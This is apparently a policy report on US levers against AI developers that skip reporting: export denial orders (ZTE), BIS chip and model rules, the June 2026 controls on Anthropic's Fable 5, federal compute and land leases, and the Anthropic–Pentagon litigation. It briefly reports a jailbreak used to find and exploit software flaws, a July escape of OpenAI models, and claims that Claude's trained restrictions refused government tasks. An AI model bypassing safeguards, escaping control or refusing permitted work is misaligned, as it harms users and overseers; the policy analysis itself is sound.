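ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, became subject to a denial order in 2018 after it gave US officials false reports. For years it had bought American components, built them into its equipment and sold that equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions, while hiding the evidence from investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement.

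ZTE had told BIS in two letters that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the scheme. When BIS asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that nearly all the employees had received their full 2016 bonuses. On 15 April BIS activated the suspended order, which was to run until March 2025.

American companies supplied an estimated quarter or more of the components in ZTE's equipment, including Qualcomm chips for many of its phones. ZTE had few quick substitutes for them. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, the company told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had ceased.

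Four days later, President Trump moved to reverse the decision. He wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE "back into business, fast", complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost, and told the Commerce Department to arrange it. The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time, and many members of Congress from both parties objected that the president was using a law enforcement decision to bargain.

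Under the settlement that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced on 7 June, ZTE paid a further $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the terms again. It had to replace its board and senior leadership within 30 days and accept a compliance team, chosen by BIS, for ten years. BIS also imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it, and lifted the existing order on 13 July after ZTE had deposited the escrow money.

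The Senate had voted 85 to 10 in June for a defence bill that would have restored the ban. Negotiators dropped that provision from the final version but kept a separate restriction on federal purchases of ZTE equipment. The same Act contained ECRA, so the ZTE order came under the older legal framework. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018.

ZTE's first false promise to BIS, about disciplining 39 people, would have been a minor matter at a company with a clean record. It did ZTE so much harm because the settlement had made the denial order depend on ZTE telling BIS the truth. A US agency could put the same condition in a settlement with an AI developer, but only if the developer had first broken an export rule.

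The full order lasted three months, and ZTE's main operations stopped within the first month. A government may hesitate to use a sanction that can close a company, and may reverse it once the damage spreads to workers, customers and diplomacy. The settlement was easier to sustain because ZTE, though it had lost its managers and paid a great deal, could trade under the threat that the suspended order would be reimposed.

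### Reporting as the price of access

BIS has already drafted rules that offered companies access to advanced technology in return for information and security promises. The most ambitious was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, but exempted trusted buyers or made licences easier for them to get. Close allies could buy with few restrictions, countries under US arms embargoes remained mostly shut out, and most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import.

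Data-centre operators could apply for an authorisation to exceed the caps. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the operators' basic security obligations were due to start in January 2026. Operators would also have had to report regularly to BIS. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the arrangement as access to the most advanced US models, and the chips needed to train them, in exchange for accepting safety and security measures.

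The rule also created the first export classification for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that lawmakers use for frontier training runs. A developer that wanted to store such weights in certain countries would have had to apply to BIS first, and BIS would have learned from the application that the model existed.

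In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. So nobody knows whether operators would have reported honestly or whether BIS would have cut off those that did not.

The formal end came with a different rule, on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, and BIS had accepted since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the new rule narrows that position, without abandoning it, by controlling exports of the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered,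 in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H200s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators must count linked data centres together. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so an operator that fails to come forward risks losing future access to chips.

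The rule also ties export permission more directly to reporting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. They don't need one if the chips are for a qualifying company with a US headquarters or parent and they report the transaction. If the developer in the example put its data centre in Malaysia instead of the Emirates, the exporter could report the transaction instead of getting a licence, but failing to report it would be an export violation.

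Neither rule required developers to report training runs, and the November rule puts the reporting duty on whoever ships or transfers the chips, which may be a server company. But BIS could use the same method for training by letting a developer send chips to Malaysia without a licence only if the developer gave notice before using them for a run above 10^26 operations. This condition would cover only training on exported chips. BIS might try to extend it to all of a developer's training worldwide, though a company could reasonably object that a run in Texas is unrelated to a shipment to Malaysia.

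### Who would feel the loss

A refused licence hurts the seller as well as the buyer. Chip makers lose the sale even if only the developer failed to report, and cloud companies may be left with empty data centres. The early effect of the November rule suggests the possible scale, although that rule concerns Chinese customers, not reporting. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

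Developers that also run large cloud businesses abroad would be the most exposed. They need a steady supply of licences, exceptions and authorisations to keep their foreign data centres up to date, so BIS could hurt them by withholding these, without doing anything as extreme as issuing a denial order. Because these companies are so large, a ban would also disrupt the foreign hospitals, banks and governments that rely on their servers.

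A developer that rents its computers may never apply for an export licence, because its cloud provider does so. Refusing the licence would therefore punish the provider first. If an American developer trained only in the United States, even an order denying its export privileges would leave much of its work untouched, because it could buy chips at home. ZTE was more exposed because it depended on imported components.

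The law is unsettled on whether a developer exports its model when it serves foreign customers. A customer in Paris who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer, not the model's weights. BIS has traditionally not treated the use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the user cannot download the software or get controlled technology. On that view, export sanctions would barely affect a developer's sales abroad. If access to a model does count as an export, a single letter could cut off every foreign user, along with any foreign staff who work on the model. The government took the second view in June 2026.

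### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first version of its powerful Mythos-class model for the general public. Its safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards, was for a restricted group working on cyber defence. A person close to the company told Reuters that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

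Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

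Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. A senior administration official gave another reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the company had not taken the government's request to fix the flaw seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied that, saying that the first call contained no details, that executives were in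 touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

A security flaw and a quarrel over Anthropic's response to it led to the controls. Nobody in the government accused the company of failing to report a training run or a model. Some observers suspected another motive, because the Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

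Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that the power came from a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

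More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter two days later. Their support strengthens the claim that this jailbreak added little danger, but the government may still have been right to worry about later ones, since Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that worked across many kinds of request.

#### Doubtful legal ground

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is an ECRA power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other is the EAR provision that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

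Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreign person. The letter also treated the model as the controlled item, while the diffusion rule had covered only weights. It treated remote use as an export too, a view BIS had rejected in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought BIS had none.

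A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The November rule leaves that question unresolved, because it covers computing power in data centres, not people's use of a hosted model, and it deleted the classification for model weights that the diffusion rule had created. A government that wanted to restrict another developer's model would probably have to rely on a letter again.

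In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the Anthropic controls had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global reported. He said none was needed because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's AI testing body, as the part of the department that does such assessments. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

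Skipping review is justified as a way to act quickly, and a real emergency might require that. But in this case the government had tested the model before release, and another department might have asked whether a worldwide ban was the right response to a flaw that other models shared.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that their work had produced significant progress. He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Export controls on Fable 5 remained.

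The letter, though sent to another company, also changed OpenAI's plans without any formal order. On the same day, OpenAI said it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, after officials had asked it to limit the launch. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

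Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, after an 18-day shutdown. In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists further promises that Anthropic announced, including giving the government access to frontier models before release, sharing information about jailbreaks quickly and setting aside computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

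Lutnick kept the power to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public.

This reserved power comes close to an export sanction for failing to report. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about malicious activity, and if it does not, Commerce can threaten to take its models off the market again. ZTE's second settlement similarly combined a suspended penalty with a list of promises, but it was backed by a published order and followed proven violations, whereas Anthropic's promises follow no finding that it broke any rule. None of the published commitments requires notice when a training run begins, though pre-release access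 would let the government see a model before the public does.

Kessler suggested that the threat extends to other developers, although the June executive order behind the voluntary framework had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company could reasonably take that as a warning that it might lose its foreign market if it stayed silent. To act on the warning, BIS would still have to find a risk of diversion.

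Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, challenged this approach in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, and cited the escape of OpenAI's models in July as proof that the government could not be passive. But they complained that nobody could predict when it would act, and argued that customers who feared they might suddenly lose access to an American model would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the June shutdown.

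The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions. They asked what its standards and legal authority were and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal. They also asked whether officials had used the prospect of export controls to make developers change their models. On the day of the letter, according to Fortune (2026), the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the contents or say when companies would start using it.

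## What would losing government computing resources cost a developer?

The US government supplies some of the resources used to train AI models. It lets outside researchers use its supercomputers, and it has begun offering land to companies that want to build data centres. A developer large enough to lend the government computing power, as Anthropic promised to do for joint research when its export controls ended, would lose little if it could no longer use public supercomputers. Losing a data-centre site could do far more harm. But the government has mostly chosen investment firms and contractors for its sites, so a developer would usually be a customer of those companies rather than a tenant of the government.

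### Supercomputers and research programmes

The Energy Department's national laboratories house some of the world's most powerful computers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission* describes plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips that Argonne is building near Chicago with the department, Nvidia and Oracle. Two smaller AI machines, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, are to have about 10,000 chips each.

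If each of Solstice's chips performed 10^15 operations a second in practice, the machine could reach the 10^26-operation threshold in under twelve days. A developer that lost the use of it could rent the same computing power elsewhere. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, a run of that size would cost about $83 million, less than one per cent of the AI spending that would make a company a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

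A university team would find it much harder to replace public computing. Renting 1,000 of the chips for 30 days would cost about $2.2 million, more than many research groups could pay. That run would use only about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the threshold, so the team would have nothing to report. The same is true of most users of the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Cutting off research computing would hurt universities and small laboratories most, but they are the least likely to break a rule about frontier training.

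A start-up might get enough time on Solstice to cross the threshold. The government would then hardly need a report, because the laboratory could see how many chips the start-up was using and for how long, and could pass those records to the Commerce Department if the terms of access allowed it.

The largest developers have closer ties to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. FedScoop reported that 24 technology companies had joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Members can work with the laboratories' scientists, but much of the computing power comes from the companies. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had pledged more than $800 million in support, including computing, cloud services, access to AI models, expertise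 and money. If the department expelled a developer for failing to report a training run, the developer would keep its computers but lose research partners and some prestige, and the department would lose the developer's support.

Federally funded scientists have more at stake. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* describes the new American Science Cloud, which links models, data and powerful computers across the national laboratories. Researchers benefit because somebody else has already paid for these resources, but that matters much less to a company that sells cloud services itself.

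### Federal land

Large data centres need a lot of electricity, and the government owns old industrial sites with power lines, water and space. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025. It has since sought developers for several of them, including Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site in Kentucky.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the Paducah project, a 1.8-gigawatt campus with more than $100 billion of private investment, due for completion in 2031. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling, the campus could run about 900,000 chips, nine times as many as Solstice, and reach the 10^26 threshold in about 31 hours. The energy company NextEra plans to build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and a large amount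 of battery storage to support the campus.

Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the campus. The government also chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at South Carolina's Savannah River Site, which once made materials for nuclear weapons. That choice is not a final award, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The Army made similar choices in March 2026, according to *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). It chose Carlyle, another investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

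None of these four companies trains frontier models. They would build the halls and earn money from whoever used the computers, possibly including the largest developers. Taking back the land to punish a developer would therefore mean evicting its landlord and any other customers in the building.

Closing a data centre on a military base would also deprive the government of computing power or emergency electricity. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army will receive part of each data centre's computing power, for its weapons systems and decision-making tools, in exchange for the lease. In November the Army opened nine bases to data-centre builders. They must supply their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have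 questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that the Air Force wants the first right to buy power from some of its tenants during an outage. Once a base depends on a data centre for computing or emergency power, its commander has a strong reason to oppose closing the data centre.

Most of these projects are also too new for their loss to do much harm. The Army expects Fort Bliss to start at least minimal operations by fiscal 2027 and Dugway two years later. Some may never be built. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Energy Department asked for proposals at Oak Ridge in September 2025, but by August 2026 was not accepting them and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

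### Disclosure as a condition of the lease

For six months in 2025, federal policy linked access to federal land to disclosure. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), President Biden's order of 14 January, told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them to companies that would build frontier data centres.

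The order required the departments, as far as the law allowed, to make bidders describe the frontier training they planned to do on the site. This would have given the government some notice of training before the data centre existed. The order counted a model as frontier if its performance, or the computing power used to make it, roughly matched that of the best models at the time, rather than using the 10^26 threshold. The definition would therefore have kept up with the technology without amendment.

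The departments were also to write further duties into the leases, where they judged this to be in the national interest. Companies owning or operating the data centres would have had to:

- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to allow research and evaluations on models
- report who was investing in the site and in the models running there
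- help with regular assessments of the models' effects on national security
- offer the government access to the models at market rates or better
- plan to make spare computing power available to start-ups and small firms.

The testing agreement would have covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". Renting space from an investment firm would not have exempted a developer, although the firm would have needed to put matching terms in its own contracts.

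However, the order's section on federal sites contained no rule that a tenant would lose its lease for withholding a report. It called for penalties only in connection with new rules to protect computing hardware. The departments would have had to rely on the usual remedies for breach of a lease or negotiate a specific penalty for not reporting. A company that disliked the conditions could also have built on private land.

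President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land but does not require developers to test models, report investors or describe planned training. It also drops the requirement that tenants match their electricity use with new clean power, and it supports gas, coal and nuclear equipment, among other things. The Energy Department invited offers for Oak Ridge and Paducah only after this change, so the January conditions did not apply to either site.

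### Could a missed report end a lease?

Even without the January conditions, federal leases contain terms that an official could use against a developer. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, describe Army leases of up to 50 years that require tenants to obey all applicable laws during construction and operation. The Department of Energy's abandoned Oak Ridge offer, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), has similar terms, which probably indicate what the department would want elsewhere.

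| | Army land | Energy Department land at Oak Ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the lease early | At any time, unless the Secretary gives up this power | On conditions that the lease sets |
| Obeying the law | Tenant must follow all applicable laws | Use of the land must follow all applicable laws |
| Inspection | The agency may inspect | Officials may enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency |
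| When the lease ends | Tenant restores the land | Tenant removes what the government does not want to keep, and restores the land |

The duty to obey the law is the most useful of these for enforcing AI reporting. If the FRONTIER Act had passed and the unregistered developer from the earlier sections were the tenant, doing the training in its data centre on federal land would be an unlawful use of the land and a breach of the lease. The agency would not need a special AI clause, but it would still need to show that the lease allowed termination for that kind of breach.

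This argument is much weaker if the training happened elsewhere, because a run in a private data centre in Texas does not make the developer's use of a site in Tennessee unlawful. It also fails if the tenant is Brookfield or a similar firm, since that firm would not have broken the reporting law. At Oak Ridge, the department reserved the right to refuse a sublease for "any justifiable reason", so it could have kept an unregistered developer from becoming a subtenant. But many developers rent computing power rather than space, and a contract for computing power may not count as a sublease.

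The power to revoke a military lease at any time is probably weaker than it looks. Under the U.S. Code's *Leases* provision for military land, the Secretary can leave this power out of a lease if doing so would promote national defence or the public interest. Banks are unlikely to lend billions of dollars for a building that an official could close at will, so a long data-centre lease would probably limit or omit the power. The developer could insist on this before signing.

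Where the government could end a lease, the developer's loss might be very large. The Oak Ridge terms let the government keep the tenant's buildings without paying for them, or make the tenant demolish them at its own expense. If the Paducah lease had the same terms and the government ended it after the site was completed, more than $100 billion of investment would be at risk, although the owner could move the chips. That is about 27,000 times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for a year without registration. Few officials would use such a sanction for an unfiled form, and developers know that. The threat would be more believable if the lease provided for smaller steps first, such as higher rent or a ban on new training runs at the site until the tenant filed.

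Doran and colleagues warn that developers who give the government incomplete or inaccurate information risk False Claims Act liability and debarment, as other contractors do. If a future lease asked about training runs, those sanctions could apply to incomplete or inaccurate answers.

### Refusing land, money or a faster permit

The government could more easily refuse a new benefit than take back an old one. The July order directs the Interior and Energy departments to consult the Commerce Department about which project sponsors should receive sites. Commerce, which would also hold the FRONTIER Act registrations, could advise against giving land to a developer that had not registered. The government would not have to terminate a lease or demolish a building. A rejected developer might sue, but it would have lost only the chance to win a site.

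The order also offers help that does not depend on federal land. It directs Commerce to set up financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. Other provisions are meant to speed up environmental reviews and permits on both private and federal land. A project can qualify by, for example, adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or having a sponsor that has committed at least $500 million.

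These benefits are aimed at big projects, so withholding them would affect large developers more than university laboratories. Delay would probably matter more than the lost subsidy. A company that has bought thousands of chips loses money each month they sit without power, and its competitors may meanwhile release better models. But officials could not lawfully refuse a permit just because the developer had not registered a model. An air-quality permit, for example, depends on pollution. They would have a stronger legal case for denying the project priority, which would leave the developer in the ordinary queue.

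How much losing a federal site would hurt a developer depends on its alternatives. Doran and colleagues think that environmental reviews, consultation with communities and tribes, and lease negotiations may make building on federal land too slow and difficult to keep up with the rapid growth of data centres. A developer that can afford a private site with its own power supply may prefer to build there. The government has the most leverage over a developer that has spent heavily on planning a federal site but has not yet signed the lease, because the developer would have to start again elsewhere.

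## What limits do the courts set on cutting off an AI company?

A developer that loses federal contracts, a data-centre site or permission to export can ask a court to restore them. No court is known to have ruled on a sanction for failing to report AI training. The best guide is the litigation over the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic in early 2026, in which two federal courts reached opposite results within a month of each other. The judges addressed several arguments that an unregistered developer would make, although the dispute did not concern reporting.

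### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

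In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

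On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies soon began cutting off access.

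The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and complaining of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded the company under both supply-chain statutes, section 3252 (for national security systems) and section 4713 (for information technology generally). The next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

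Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under section 4713. The rest of the case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco, who blocked the two directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. The judges thought that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that as a result Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

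### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In the D.C. Circuit it presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be about 550 times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for a year without registration.

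Much of the threat to Anthropic came from customers outside government. Companies had to choose between the military and Anthropic under a literal reading of Hegseth's post, even if their use of Claude had nothing to do with defence. Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

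The estimates are Anthropic's own, and the full loss never happened because Judge Lin's injunction came within a month. The government cited reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing, but Judge Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was in force by then. The Pentagon's section 4713 exclusion was also in force, however, which suggests that Anthropic could survive losing military work and that the ban on dealing with military contractors was the greater danger. The narrower exclusion can still affect private companies' decisions. After the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

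### Two rulings

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions reviewed | The two directives and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
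| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. Openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur | Yes. Its restrictions could stop Claude working as the military needed |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic had no warning or chance to respond, and nothing was urgent | Yes. The department gave prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest the decision |

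The disagreement is partly due to the different statutes. Judge Lin read section 3252, which requires an adversary, as aimed at covert acts and hacking. Section 4713 does not require an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with a broader phrase about otherwise manipulating a product. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court. Its critical commentary, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control. On that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant.

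Judge Henderson thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. But the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is true, but most software suppliers can do the same, so it is hard to say where the government's power would end.

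The judges also emphasised different facts. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The majority was more concerned that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a company that cannot tamper with an installed model may still have trained it to refuse certain tasks.

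The judges disagree most sharply about motive. The majority opinion, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract and acted only when talks over the disputed term collapsed. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials first raised the idea after the dispute reached the press. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved the company.

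Judge Lin considered a broader set of actions. A ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors is hard to explain as a response to one contract term, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The case for the narrower Pentagon exclusion is stronger, though Michael's "very close" email weakens it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues that the legislative history contradicts the dictionary definition the panel relied on (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in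 which it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favour (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed against Judge Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any government appeal against her August ruling has attracted little notice.

### Notice and a hearing

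If the FRONTIER Act passed and an official excluded the unregistered developer described in the earlier examples, the developer's first complaint would probably be that nobody had heard its side.

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. A company does not own contracts it has yet to win, so excluded contractors usually rely on a doctrine called "stigma-plus", which requires them to show that the government both damaged their reputation and took away a legal right or status. The leading case is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them alcohol. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The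 listing met this test because it hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts.

Bad publicity alone would not give a company a due process claim. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that due process did not protect a company from losses caused by the market's reaction to a government order. If the Commerce Department published a list of unregistered developers and private customers left, a listed developer would probably have no claim, but it would have one if the list also stopped it from bidding on government contracts.

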